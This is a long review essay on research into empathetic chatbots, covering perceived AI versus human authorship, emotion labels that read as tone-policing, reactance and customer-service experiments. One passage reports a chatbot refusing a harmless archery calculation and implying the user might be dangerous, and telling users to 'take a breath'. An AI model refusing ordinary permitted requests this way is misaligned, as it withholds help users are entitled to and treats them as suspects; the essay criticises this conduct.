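In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, gave them a reply written by either a human or an AI system, and varied which of the two was named as the author. AI replies made people feel more heard, and AI was better at detecting emotions, but people felt less heard when they believed that a machine had written the reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by both when the stated author was the true one. The AI's better wording roughly made up for people knowing that a machine had written it.

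*Empathy on Demand* (2026), a later study of support after verbal harassment, found the same advantage in wording. Participants rated how heard the replies made them feel, and replies from language models averaged 5.43, compared with 4.15 for those from human experts and 4.39 for those from other people. Participants also felt more able to cope after reading the models' replies. If detecting emotions accurately is part of this advantage, a chatbot that names the wrong emotion loses the advantage but still faces the penalty.

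The penalty for believed AI authorship is larger for some kinds of empathy than for others. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, reports nine studies of AI-written replies with 6,282 people. Participants found the replies more empathic when they believed a human had written them, and the difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Ratings also fell when participants suspected that AI had helped a human author. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers judged advice less empathic when it was attributed to AI, though the standardised difference was fairly small (0.27). They rated advice attributed to a doctor working with AI no higher. The stated author did not affect how easy they found the advice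 to understand.

Participants interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) doubted that a chatbot could care about them or share their feelings, but still thought it could understand them. A wrong label undermines this belief that the chatbot understands them, which is the kind of empathy people are most willing to credit to a machine.

A wrong label may also do less damage when it comes from a machine, because people don't much expect a machine to judge them. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) first asked 199 adults how strongly they agreed that humans and AI systems could form negative judgments of people. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 6.20 for humans and 3.76 for AI. In the first main experiment, 600 people imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them, wrote about it to either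 a co-worker or an AI system, and then heard the same recorded message of support. Those who believed the message came from AI were less afraid that the supporter thought badly of them (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and felt less anxious and stressed. The results were similar in a second experiment with 1,099 people, where the human was a stranger on a support line.

"You shouldn't be so upset" is partly a judgment, so it should hurt less coming from something people don't expect to judge them. But Raveendhran and Foulk tested a supportive message. They also collected their data for both experiments in 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and they acknowledge that expectations of AI may change as people use it more.

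Ratings of single replies also may not predict how people react in a live conversation. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 155 typed conversations about news articles, 96 of them with chatbots built on older GPT models. The chatbots had instructions to be highly empathetic. People rated them as less empathic than human partners but rated the conversations with them as better. One question was whether the partner had "genuine empathy", which many people would deny to any machine, but the chatbots also scored lower on seeing the other person's point of view. Users can evidently enjoy talking to a chatbot even if they don't think it understands them very well.

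A machine's wrong label probably feels less like a personal slight than a human's would. But it could be just as strong a sign that nobody has taken in the message, and it may have worse consequences when the chatbot is the only way to get a refund. These experiments don't settle the question, because they varied who wrote a supportive reply but not whether the reply named the right emotion.

### Can a wrong guess still help?

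One argument for letting chatbots guess what users feel is that people in the privacy study credited a chatbot with understanding when it recognised feelings they had not stated. They were less impressed when it only repeated their own words. Recognising unstated feelings requires guessing, and the chatbot will sometimes be wrong. A wrong guess might still show concern and prompt users to explain what they do feel.

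Users may also see more effort in a chatbot's sympathy than the costly-signal argument implies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between a deck of replies written by humans and a deck written by AI, each labelled with its true source. They preferred the human deck, but when they chose the AI deck, they felt more heard and thought more effort had gone into the reply, even though they knew AI had written it.

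But the feelings those replies addressed were easy to guess. In one scenario, the participant arrives to visit her father and finds that he has died in his sleep, so a writer can be fairly sure that condolences will fit. In the experiments with imagined scenarios, the replies existed before participants wrote three words for what they felt, so the replies could not respond to those words. A full reply to a bereavement also looks like it took more effort than "I understand how upsetting this must be."

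The argument is strongest for a user who has hinted at distress. If someone writes that this is her third message about a missing refund and that her rent is due tomorrow, "That sounds worrying" may be wrong (she may be furious), but it shows that the chatbot noticed the deadline. The customer with the double charge gave no such hint. If the chatbot guesses her mood wrong, she has to correct it, and she may also resent a machine for presuming to know her feelings at all, which is closer to reactance than to invalidation. If she writes more afterwards, she may only be explaining the double charge again, as patients keep describing their symptoms when a doctor reassures them too quickly.

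## When does an emotion label sound like tone-policing?

Suppose the customer with the double charge writes again: "I've now asked twice. Who can approve this refund?" The chatbot replies, "I can tell you're upset. Let's take a breath and work through this together." She wanted a name or a department, but the chatbot tried to soothe her. She may conclude that the shop sees her complaint as a symptom of being upset, and so will wait for her to calm down rather than check whether it charged her twice.

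A customer who only feels misunderstood can explain the problem again, but if she suspects tone-policing, she expects a second explanation to count against her because her persistence will look like more of the same emotion.

### From a reason to a symptom

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), describes what this customer fears. "Why are you angry?" can be a request for a justification or for a cause. If I tell a friend I'm angry because he was late again, he may answer that he had warned me he would be. We are then arguing about whether my anger is justified. A sexist who says that a woman is only angry because she is shrill treats the question as one about causes. Srinivasan calls this a shift from the "space of reasons" to the "space of causes", and it hides the possibility that the woman has good grounds for her anger.

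An emotion label doesn't always shift attention from a customer's complaint to her feelings. "You're angry because we charged you twice" includes the reason for her anger and more or less concedes her complaint. "You seem upset" leaves her to guess what the chatbot thinks caused her mood, and if advice about breathing comes next, she will probably decide that it is blaming her temperament. This can happen whether or not the label is right, but a calm customer has more to resent because the chatbot has treated her complaint as a feeling she doesn't have.

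In *Tone Policing and the Assertion of Authority* (2022), an essay for the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Alice MacLachlan argues that a tone-policer claims conversational, epistemic and emotional authority over the other person. Conversational authority is the power to decide when a conversation needs correcting and by what standard. People normally settle this between them as they talk. The tone-policer treats the other person as having lost her say by showing emotion, and sets the rules alone. MacLachlan contrasts this with appealing to something both people recognise, such as being at a funeral. A calm person who is mislabelled loses her say because of an emotion she never showed.

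A repost of the essay opens with a narrower definition by the writer Ijeoma Oluo. She says tone-policing usually means that a privileged person shifts a conversation from oppression to how people are discussing it. A dispute over a refund doesn't fit that definition, but the customer is still the weaker party because the shop has her money and controls what the chatbot can do.

### Denying an emotion to save an argument

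People sometimes reject an emotion label because accepting it would weaken their case. In *Fragile men and fishy arguments*, Baxter-Webb, Elder and Kapogianni (2026) analysed a 45-post Twitter quarrel among six people in 2022 about a crude joke at women's expense. One man defended the joke and criticised a woman who had mocked the joker's photograph. After his 15th post, another woman asked why he was getting offended on the joker's behalf. He replied that he wasn't offended at all and had simply defended a point of view. She told him he clearly was offended. When she asked a third time why he was so offended, he accused her of wanting to shout without listening.

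Baxter-Webb and colleagues separate feeling offended, which nobody else can observe, from taking offence, which people do in public. They judged that the man had taken offence because he had called the women's conduct toxic and sexist and had insulted them, but what he felt remains unknown. They argue that the dispute was really about his wish to look like the rational party, rather than about his feelings, because an offended person looks less objective.

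A user's denial of an emotion is hard to interpret from chat logs. A user who types "I'm not upset" may be reporting her state accurately, or she may be saying it so that her complaint doesn't seem driven by emotion. Her answer to a researcher in private, with no refund at stake, is better evidence of whether the label was wrong.

The man had used the same tactic himself. He told one of the women that the joke was "not worth getting offended for". In a later post, he said he was acknowledging her offence, then called her attitude toxic. So acknowledging someone's emotion can be part of an attack. The women didn't deny being offended, and the one he had addressed argued that they had every right to be. A calm customer can't honestly argue that, so she can only deny the emotion.

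The researchers found this thread by searching for "joke" alongside terms such as "offensive" and "snowflake", so it can't show how often people strategically deny emotions.

### What onlookers conclude

The customer's fear that a label will discredit her complaint has some experimental support. In *Words Like Weapons*, Frasca, Leskinen and Warner (2022) asked 86 undergraduates to read about a disagreement in which one character told another to "calm down". The character told to calm down was a woman in some versions and a man in others. Readers judged the woman's argument significantly less legitimate than the man's, and how emotional they thought the character was statistically accounted for the difference. A second experiment, with 126 people and different stories in which one character called the other "emotional", produced the same result. When the researchers showed video versions to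 251 people, they did not find the effect.

The participants were all onlookers, so nobody measured how it feels to hear "calm down" or whether the person who hears it becomes angrier. The reported comparison is between a woman and a man who received the same label, so it can't show how readers would have judged the woman without it. They might have thought less of her argument anyway.

Forbes' *Labeling Women As ‘Emotional’ Undermines Their Credibility, New Study Shows* nevertheless presents the result as a loss of credibility for women but not men, and omits the video experiment. The article does quote the researchers' useful finding that readers believed the label when it described a woman but not when it described a man in identical circumstances.

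Comes Now's newsletter article *Calm Down!* gives the researchers' explanation for the video result. Someone reading the story may imagine the woman folding her arms or rolling her eyes, while someone watching it can see how she behaves. If so, the label does the most damage when onlookers have little other evidence of how the person is behaving, so Frasca and colleagues warn about email, text and instant messages. But the video experiment had more participants than the other two combined, so the earlier results may also have been partly due to chance.

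*Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger* (McCormick-Huhn and Shields, 2021) reports an experiment in which people saw an illustrated story about an angry employee. The employee learns that a manager has given his or her project to someone else, and two co-workers overhear the employee complaining angrily on the phone. In some versions, one co-worker then tells the other that the employee is being oversensitive. In the rest, neither comments, which provides the missing comparison.

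Among 234 students, a co-worker's comment that an angry employee was "oversensitive" had no significant effect on any rating of the employee. Among 268 online workers, it lowered one of six ratings, how warranted they thought this kind of emotion was, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. In a later experiment, a supportive comment raised that rating by about the same amount. The employee in these stories was clearly angry, so "oversensitive" dismissed a real emotion rather than attributing one the employee did not feel. Participants could also see the anger and what had provoked it, which may be why the co-worker's opinion had so little effect.

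A conversation with a shop's chatbot usually has no audience, but it gains one if the chatbot passes the customer to a human agent. An agent who reads "I can tell you're upset" among a few short messages about a refund has no face or voice to check it against, much like the people who read the stories by Frasca and colleagues. The label could then affect how the agent handles the complaint, even if the customer had ignored it.

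The particular emotion a chatbot names might matter too. *The interpersonal effects of distinct emotions in online reviews* (2021) describes two experiments, with 242 students and 252 people recruited online, in which participants read a restaurant review. They considered anger less appropriate in a review than disappointment or disgust, judged the angry reviewer more irrational and found the angry review less informative. They were also keener to visit the restaurant after reading it. These reviewers expressed the emotions themselves, but if an agent reacts the same way to anger that a chatbot has attributed to someone, the agent could take a disappointed customer's account less seriously because the chatbot called her angry.

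### Whose anger people notice

In a review of research on women leaders, Brescoll (2016) cites a poll in which more than 90 percent of Americans said women were the more emotional sex. People believe women express every emotion more than men do except anger and pride, which they see as masculine. The stereotype would lead people to call a woman emotional more readily than angry. But McCormick-Huhn and Shields note that another stereotype portrays Black women as overly angry. A Black physician quoted in *Gender discrimination among women healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic* said colleagues called her aggressive for expressing ideas that would have counted as assertive from a man.

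People also explain the same emotion differently depending on who shows it. According to *The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace*, Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009) showed that people attribute men's emotions to the situation and women's to their disposition. The title of their paper begins "She's Emotional. He's Having a Bad Day". Calling someone emotional ends the discussion in the way Srinivasan describes, while saying he is having a bad day at least leaves room to ask what went wrong.

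Whether people judge women more harshly than men for anger is less certain. Brescoll and Uhlmann found in 2008 that people rated angry White women at work as less competent than angry White men and gave them lower status and pay. McCormick-Huhn and Shields expected to confirm this in early 2018 and found the reverse. The students in their study rated the status that the angry White woman deserved at 4.14 out of 7, against 3.78 for the White man, and later participants also rated a Black woman's anger more favourably than a White man's. That advantage was clearest among people who believed that women get fewer opportunities at work, and the researchers suspected that the #MeToo movement had changed opinions. *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race* reports the older pattern, with angry women receiving the least status.

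These experiments concern people who were angry. They don't measure how often observers see anger in calm people, the error that would matter most for the returns customer.

A user's past experience probably also affects how they hear a label. The lawyer who writes Comes Now says that male opposing counsel often told her to "calm down" when she had only stated a position firmly, and that one of them liked to add "we're all friends here". She took this as an attempt to demean what she was saying. If a chatbot sends the same words to her and to a man who has rarely heard them, she has more reason to hear them as a put-down, even though the chatbot has no information about either of them.

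A physician in the study of healthcare workers recalled someone telling her that the women in her division were "emotional" when they asked for more staff at administrative meetings. She reported feeling "angry that all voices were not being heard". This is one respondent's account of one incident, and she doesn't say how the women felt when they made the request. But her anger was about a staffing request turning into a discussion of the people making it.

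### When anger is justified, and when tone is the problem

A speaker can also avoid a complaint by warning that anger won't help. Srinivasan begins with the 1965 Cambridge Union debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. After Baldwin spoke of slavery and its legacy, Buckley did not dispute the history but asked what anyone should now do about it, and warned that Black anger would meet white violence. Srinivasan calls this kind of warning the counterproductivity critique. She grants for the sake of argument that anger generally makes things worse, and asks whether it can still be a fitting response to what has happened.

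On her account, anger is apt only if it responds to a real moral violation, whereas disappointment involves only wishing that something had gone differently. The angry person must also know of the violation, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. Someone who rages for the rest of her life because a friend lied about liking her cooking fails the last condition.

A customer could meet all of these conditions if a shop charged her twice and refused, without explanation, to refund her. Suppose the chatbot tells her, "I'll be able to help you faster if we keep this calm." That may be true, but it is irrelevant to whether the shop wronged her. Srinivasan compares such answers to an unfaithful lover telling his partner that anger will only make him cheat more. The partner now has a second reason to be angry, because he has refused to discuss whether the first reason was a good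 one.

Victims of injustice may therefore have to choose between being angry, as the facts warrant, and staying calm to protect their interests. Srinivasan considers this forced choice an injustice in itself and calls it affective injustice. She has racism and sexism in mind, which are much more serious than a disputed card payment, but the customer faces the same kind of choice if showing anger would slow down her refund.

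*Reframing Affective Injustice* disputes this account. It argues that anger is natural and sometimes permissible or useful, but because anger can either serve a righteous cause or lead a person badly astray, there is reason to doubt that it can be "apt" at all. The paper therefore finds some truth in the counterproductivity critique. Richard Carrier, summarising an essay by a writer named Cross, makes the more practical point that objecting to tone-policing is often legitimate, but not every comment on tone deserves the objection.

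Tone sometimes prevents people from getting help. An emergency call-taker tells a screaming caller to calm down because an ambulance can't leave without an address. But a typed refund request is just as easy to read when the customer is furious. Her tone becomes a problem if she threatens or abuses a human agent. The shop can then say that it won't continue a conversation that contains threats, though it must still answer her refund request. This is closer to MacLachlan's funeral than to tone-policing, because the customer can check the rule against what she typed, and the shop has made no claim about her feelings.

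Refusing to discuss a justified complaint is wrong whether the customer is angry or calm, so the philosophical disagreement about apt anger matters less than it seems when a chatbot wrongly labels a customer as angry. A calm customer needs the chatbot to respond to her message without assuming she is angry.

### ChatGPT's "take a breath"

The best-known such complaints concern GPT‑5.2 Instant, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI replaced as the default in March 2026. According to Entrepreneur, Reddit users objected that it assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. It told them to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling". One user joked that nobody had ever calmed down on being told to. Some people cancelled their subscriptions over what they considered therapy-speak. Hall noted in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* that the replies had become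 familiar enough to inspire memes.

When OpenAI released GPT‑5.3 Instant to all users on 3 March 2026, it conceded in the announcement that the older model made unwarranted assumptions about users' intent and emotions and could come across as overbearing. It also posted on X that it had heard the feedback "loud and clear".

An example about archery shows the assumptions about intent most clearly. A user asks for help with trajectory calculations for a very long shot. GPT‑5.2 Instant first says that it can't help anyone hit a real target at long range, and eventually asks whether the question is for a game, a story or real archery. GPT‑5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's weight and the distance. The older reply implies that the user may be dangerous, much as "take a breath" implies that a user may need care. In both cases, the user has to read about a problem they may not have before getting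 any help.

OpenAI's example about emotions is the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". The older model's reply opens with "you're not broken" and the newer model's opens more gently, but both continue to reassure the user after that.

| Part of the reply | GPT‑5.2 Instant | GPT‑5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The user isn't broken, and it isn't just them | Many capable people struggle with dating there, usually not because something is wrong with them |
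| Explanation | Five features of the city, such as long working hours and people who expect to move away, then some habits of the user's that might be to blame | Nine numbered points, one of them headed "You might not be the problem" |
| Claims about this user | None of the possible explanations means that they are "unlovable" | They tend to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth |
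| Close | A "brutally honest" question about whether the people around them want the same kind of love | The cause is usually a mixture of circumstances and "Not a personal failure" |

Later in its reply, the newer model addresses the user directly and makes more claims about the user's inner life than the older one did. Some of these claims may be well founded. The reply mentions that the user is about to move to New York, which the question doesn't, so the model presumably drew on earlier conversations. A list of what someone wants from a relationship is also easier to accept than the suggestion that she might think she is broken. OpenAI removed the most irritating sentence, but the model still makes claims about what the user wants or fears.

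Neither reply is a clear case of tone-policing. The older model answered the question at length and added reassurance to its explanation. "Stop. Take a breath." is closer, because it orders the user to calm down before the conversation continues, and an order may also provoke reactance. Some of the complaints are therefore probably more about condescension than about fear that ChatGPT would dismiss what the user had said. ChatGPT also has no refund to withhold, so a user who resents its tone can rephrase the question or leave, as some did.

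The complaints are weak evidence of how common the problem was. People who found "take a breath" comforting had little reason to say so on Reddit, and the memes may have led others to dislike a phrase they would otherwise have ignored. Nobody recorded what the complaining users felt when they typed their questions, so some labels may have been correct but unwelcome.

OpenAI reported that the new model made 26.8 percent fewer factual errors on questions in fields such as medicine and law when it could search the web, but it published no comparable figure for tone. The dating example is a single pair of replies that the company selected, and it doesn't include a reaction from the person who asked. OpenAI said it was still monitoring feedback on tone and reminded users that they could adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm in the settings.

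OpenAI had reason to be cautious about users' emotions because several families sued it in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a relative's suicide. A company in that position will worry more about missing a desperate user than about annoying someone who is calm. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether "take a breath" came from efforts to protect people in distress, so the connection is only plausible. Even if it did, the phrase was a crude safeguard, because a person in danger needs much more than advice about breathing, and the user who asked about dating in San Francisco had given no sign of being in danger.

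## Why do customers resent scripted empathy from chatbots?

Some customers resent "I understand your frustration" much as they might resent "Take a breath," which tells them what to do. They react this way even though the first phrase gives no order and companies choose it because it sounds kind. One explanation is reactance, which psychologists usually study in people who face bans, warnings and advice.

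### What could sympathy threaten?

In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm assumed that people regard certain choices as their own. When someone threatens one of those choices, people feel driven to win it back, especially if it matters to them or the threat is severe. A teenager whose parents forbid a friendship may see more of the friend. People can also assert their freedom by criticizing whoever threatened it. A customer who reads "let's calm down" might type her next message in capitals, demand a human agent or decide that the chatbot is useless. A researcher would record that last reaction as a low competence rating.

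For decades, researchers had no agreed way to measure reactance and mostly inferred it from behaviour. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen argued in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005) that reactance is a blend of anger and counter-argument. Their participants read messages urging them to floss or to drink less alcohol, rated how angry and irritated they felt, and listed the thoughts they had while reading. Coders identified the counter-arguments among those thoughts. Treating anger and counter-argument as parts of one reaction fitted the data better than treating them as separate reactions.

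Both parts of this measure, counter-arguments and anger, can mislead researchers studying emotion labels. If a calm customer lists the thought "I wasn't frustrated", a coder could count it as a counter-argument, though the customer is only stating a fact. A customer whose parcel is three weeks late may be angry before the chatbot writes anything. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group with the same problem and a reply that doesn't mention emotion. Disagreement is better evidence of reactance if anger also rises.

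It is also unclear which freedom an emotion label threatens. A warning about alcohol threatens the freedom to drink, but "I understand how frustrating this must be" doesn't forbid anything. Perhaps the chatbot takes away the customer's choice of whether to bring her feelings into the conversation. That would fit the University of South Florida's use of "reactance" for crossed boundaries, but it goes beyond Brehm's idea, because people can find a remark intrusive without feeling less free.

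Communication researchers call a comforting message "person-centred" if it recognises and explores the distressed person's feelings. A message low in person-centredness denies or criticises those feelings, or tells the person how to feel. In *How the Comforting Process Fails* (2020), Tian, Solomon and Brisini found that such messages can provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom is threatened, which helps explain why the messages fail to comfort. "You'll get over it", for example, leaves the listener less free to be upset. On this evidence, a chatbot that says "there's no need to worry" should meet more resistance than one that treats the worry as reasonable.

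That prediction is less certain when the chatbot names the wrong emotion. "You have every right to be furious" is generous to a furious customer, but a calm one may feel that the chatbot is telling her how to feel, even though the line was meant to give her permission to be angry.

Chatbots that try to change people's habits face the more familiar form of reactance. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) examines how such chatbots should phrase their feedback and describes a trade-off between avoiding reactance and keeping users engaged. A shop's chatbot doesn't face this trade-off when a customer asks about opening hours, because she is already engaged and the chatbot doesn't need to persuade her to do anything.

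### Correct labels that backfired

In Han, Yin and Zhang's experiments, published in *MIS Quarterly* as *Bots with Empathy*, chatbot replies that were meant to be kind provoked reactance in customers who had suffered a service failure. Sympathy made the chatbots seem less competent and lowered satisfaction, while empathy from human agents still helped, according to the University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026).

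Customers seem to have objected to hearing sympathy from a machine, since empathy from human agents succeeded. If they disliked any mention of their frustration, or felt that sympathy wasted their time, they should have objected to a person's sympathy too, because it also delays the answer. Scripted wording can't explain the difference either if the human agents used similar phrases.

The experiments reveal less about what the chatbot did wrong, because acknowledging an emotion is different from mirroring it. The University of South Florida gives "I share your frustration" as an example of what a good employee might say. Someone who says this is claiming that the customer is frustrated and that they are too. A customer might accept the first claim and find the second absurd. Or she might not care whether the chatbot has feelings, but dislike the idea of it analysing hers. The university's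 explanation, that customers are uncomfortable with an emotion-aware machine, fits both possibilities.

These customers had a reason to be unhappy, so a label such as "frustrated" was probably right for most of them, though some may have felt very little. The university's accounts give only the direction of the effects, so it is hard to judge how much a company would lose by having its chatbot sympathise.

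If customers are uneasy because a machine can read their emotions, a wrong label might reduce that unease. A chatbot that calls a calm customer frustrated has misread her, so she has less reason to feel watched. But she has more reason to think the chatbot incompetent, so her rating could fall as far as that of a frustrated customer who is uneasy because it read her correctly. A competence score alone would not distinguish between these two reasons.

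The cause of the customer's unhappiness may also matter. In the earlier conference paper *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, Han, Yin and Zhang proposed that sympathy about a bad experience with a purchase makes a chatbot seem warmer but no more competent, while sympathy about the chatbot's own failure makes it seem less competent but no less warm. Laboratory experiments gave what they called "suggestive evidence" for both ideas.

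Suppose a chatbot asks a customer for her order number three times, then says, "It must be annoying to repeat yourself." This draws attention to the chatbot's own mistake, which sympathy about her late parcel would not do. She could conceivably rate the chatbot as more competent if it wrongly attributed her annoyance to the parcel. That advantage would probably disappear if she noticed that the chatbot was blaming the parcel for a problem the chatbot had caused, but these experiments didn't test that.

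### A machine that claims to have feelings

Han, Yin and Zhang had earlier tested a chatbot that claimed emotions of its own but attributed none to the customer. In the first of three experiments, 155 people sought help with an item missing from a retail order, according to Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022). The researchers randomly assigned them to a neutral or cheerful agent, either human or chatbot. A cheerful agent might write "I am delighted to handle your request today!" and a neutral one "I am handling your request today."

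Cheerfulness raised customers' satisfaction when it came from a human but was less effective from a chatbot. Researchers attributed this to two opposing effects. A cheerful message can lift a customer's mood, whoever sends it. But customers don't expect a machine to have feelings, and McGill University's *Bots with feelings* reports that their negative reaction to a chatbot that seemed to have them sometimes cancelled out the lift. Customers also differed in what they expected, so the same message could please one and put off another.

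When a chatbot says "I am delighted," it makes no claim about the customer's feelings, so she has no error to correct. If she dislikes the phrase, she probably finds it insincere or out of place. "I share your frustration" can seem insincere or out of place too, even when she is frustrated. If she is calm, the phrase is also wrong about her, since neither she nor the chatbot is frustrated. The researchers collected these data in 2019 and 2020, however, and customers who have since grown used to fluent chatbots may be less surprised by a cheerful one.

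Low expectations can also work in a chatbot's favour. *Why Consumers Prefer Chatbots' Simulated Empathy* (2026) reports four experiments in which 1,435 people imagined good or bad events, for example at work or in a lottery, and shared the news with a chatbot or a human. The listener responded with false empathy, a neutral reply or no reaction. People consistently preferred false empathy from a chatbot to false empathy from a human because they expected chatbots to feel less empathy, though not to be more honest.

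This seems to contradict the experiments with the cheerful chatbot, but the two sets of experiments made different comparisons. The earlier experiments compared how much adding emotion improved a neutral reply from a human and from a chatbot. The main result of the later experiments compares a chatbot's pretence with a person's. A friend who fakes delight at your promotion hurts you because they could have been delighted and weren't, but nobody can hold that against a chatbot. People might therefore dislike a chatbot's false empathy less than a friend's and still prefer a neutral reply to either.

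Imagined good news, such as a lottery win, also requires nothing of the listener except to be pleased, whereas a customer with a missing item wants the item. Most people who imagine winning a lottery also imagine being happy about it, so the scenario itself supplied the emotion. The experiments do not show whether people would be as tolerant of a chatbot that pretended to share a feeling they did not have.

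### When people want help with the feeling itself

The best evidence that a chatbot can usefully acknowledge anger comes from people who had agreed to talk about it. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih asked full-time employees in the United States to recall a recent incident at work that had made them angry. Participants described the incident and how they had felt in at least 80 words, then exchanged messages with what they believed was either an AI system or a human expert called Emily Carter, who had an invented LinkedIn profile. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the replies.

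In all four groups, the model used cognitive reappraisal, which means helping someone change a feeling by reinterpreting the event behind it. For example, it might suggest that a rude colleague had personal troubles. In two of the groups, it also had instructions to identify the emotion in each message, affirm it and claim to share it. One sample line was "Seeing you so disappointed is really bringing me down too." The final analysis covered 1,208 people.

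| Supposed partner | Approach | Rated success in regulating anger (1 to 7) | Fall in anger (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Reappraisal only | 3.44 | 0.92 |
| AI | Reappraisal with validation | 3.82 | 1.18 |
| Human | Reappraisal only | 4.03 | 1.24 |
| Human | Reappraisal with validation | 4.30 | 1.49 |

Validation helped the supposed AI on both measures, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It did not significantly change how much participants' negative feelings in general subsided, or how much they wanted to continue the conversation. Li and Shih conclude that validation narrowed the gap between AI and human partners. That is true if only the AI validates. When both did, the human label was still worth 0.48 points of rated success, compared with 0.58 when neither did. (The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the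 human groups slightly more trusting. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups.)

The model's instructions were to mirror feelings and use exclamation marks, so mirroring can't be the whole reason for the reactance that Han, Yin and Zhang found. Validation also made the AI seem more expert and no less objective, whereas sympathy made the customer-service chatbots seem less competent. Perhaps people judge competence by the task. Someone seeking help with anger may see recognising it as part of the expert's job, while a customer wants an agent who can find her parcel.

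Li and Shih's comparison group makes the result less relevant to a shop. The plain AI asked angry people to reconsider whether their colleagues deserved their anger, without first acknowledging that the anger made sense. Such advice can itself feel invalidating, so validation may have worked partly by softening it. Validation would not have that effect when a chatbot only states a fact, such as when the returns desk closes.

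The experiment also did not test wrong labels. Participants had chosen an incident that made them angry, and their average anger before the conversation was 5.31 out of 7. The model had a written account of how they felt. It must have mislabeled some participants' emotions, perhaps by calling someone hurt who was only annoyed, but Li and Shih did not ask participants whether the labels were correct. Of the participants who received sincere-sounding validation, 38 percent overlooked it and said their partner had been neutral.

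### Liking the chatbot without getting more help

A smaller study is closer to ordinary customer service, and its results favour the emotional chatbot. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 friends and relatives to imagine a computer problem, such as Word crashing whenever they opened it, and a mood, such as impatience to get home after a rough day at work. Fourteen talked to a chatbot that adapted its tone to the emotion in their messages, and the other 16 talked to one instructed to stay stoic and stick to the problem.

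On a five-point scale, people rated the emotional chatbot higher for trust (4.14 against 3.13) and knowledge (4.36 against 3.44), and they were more eager to use it again. But it did not solve significantly more problems, and negative feelings fell by similar amounts in both groups. Brun and colleagues worry that people may trust a human-sounding chatbot too much. A customer who overestimates what a sympathetic chatbot knows could follow bad advice or wait for a refund it has no power to issue.

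The emotional chatbot replied to 91 messages from 14 people, an average of 6.5 each, while the plain one replied to 68 messages from 16 people, an average of 4.25. People may have kept talking to the emotional chatbot because they enjoyed it, and several praised it as friendly. But they may also have needed more exchanges to get the same result, which a real customer would like much less.

This chatbot could easily have misread its users. It chose its tone using VADER, a program that scores text as positive or negative based on its words. Brun and colleagues report that 90 percent of the chatbot's replies matched the emotional tone of the user's message, but they only compared the VADER scores of the message and the reply, and did not check either against what the user felt. Someone who calmly writes "The app crashes and I lost my file" is using negative words to describe a bad fault. The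 study therefore shows that people liked a chatbot that responded to the tone of their text, but some of them may have received sympathy they didn't need.

The ratings need confirmation from a larger study because there were so few participants, all of whom knew the researchers. The comparison may also have favored the emotional chatbot. Telling the other chatbot to be stoic could have made its replies colder than a normal, polite answer, so people may have been reacting to that coldness as much as to the emotional chatbot's sympathy.

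The next table sets these experiments beside those of Han, Yin and Zhang.

| Experiments | What people came with | Evidence of how they felt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han, Yin and Zhang | A service failure | Something had gone wrong | Empathy from a chatbot lowered ratings; empathy from a human helped |
| *Why Consumers Prefer Chatbots' Simulated Empathy* | Imagined good or bad news | The event itself | People preferred a chatbot's false empathy to a human's |
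| Li and Shih | Anger about a remembered incident | A written account, including feelings | Validation made AI help somewhat more effective |
| Brun and colleagues | An imagined computer fault and mood | The wording of each message | The emotional chatbot earned higher ratings but solved no more problems |

Whether people wanted emotional support explains much of the pattern. Li and Shih's participants wanted it, and people who share good news usually hope for a warm reply, but customers after a service failure mainly want the company to fix the problem. Reactions also depend on whether people had already described their feelings, because a chatbot that repeats what they said doesn't show an unexpected ability to read their minds.

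The computer-fault study fits less well, since its participants wanted a technical solution and still preferred the emotional chatbot. Perhaps the difference is whether customers blame the chatbot's company for the problem. The IT assistant did not cause the Word crash, and the AI in Li and Shih's experiment was not responsible for the insult at work. A shop's chatbot speaks for the company that lost the parcel, so its sympathy can look like an attempt to apologise instead of fixing the problem. But human agents speak for the same company, and their empathy helped, so blame could explain the results only if customers think a human agent who sympathises is more likely to do something about the problem. That is plausible, since people have met human agents who bent a rule for them.

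### How customers recognise a script

Many call centres also require human agents to say they are sorry or that they understand, but research on real calls suggests that such phrases achieve little by themselves. In *Is Empathy Effective for Customer Service?* (2013), Clark, Murfett and colleagues studied calls to a multinational financial-services company. They found that expressions of feeling such as "I'm sorry" were less effective than responses that showed the agent was paying attention or understood the customer's situation. Customers also varied greatly in how much empathy they needed.

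When a shop has charged a customer's card twice, an attentive agent might say, "I can see both payments on 3 May, and the second one is our mistake." She can tell from this that the agent has looked at her account, even though the reply doesn't name an emotion. "I'm so sorry, I completely understand" would suit any complaint, so it gives her no such evidence. The specific reply would also reassure her if she were furious without puzzling her if she were calm.

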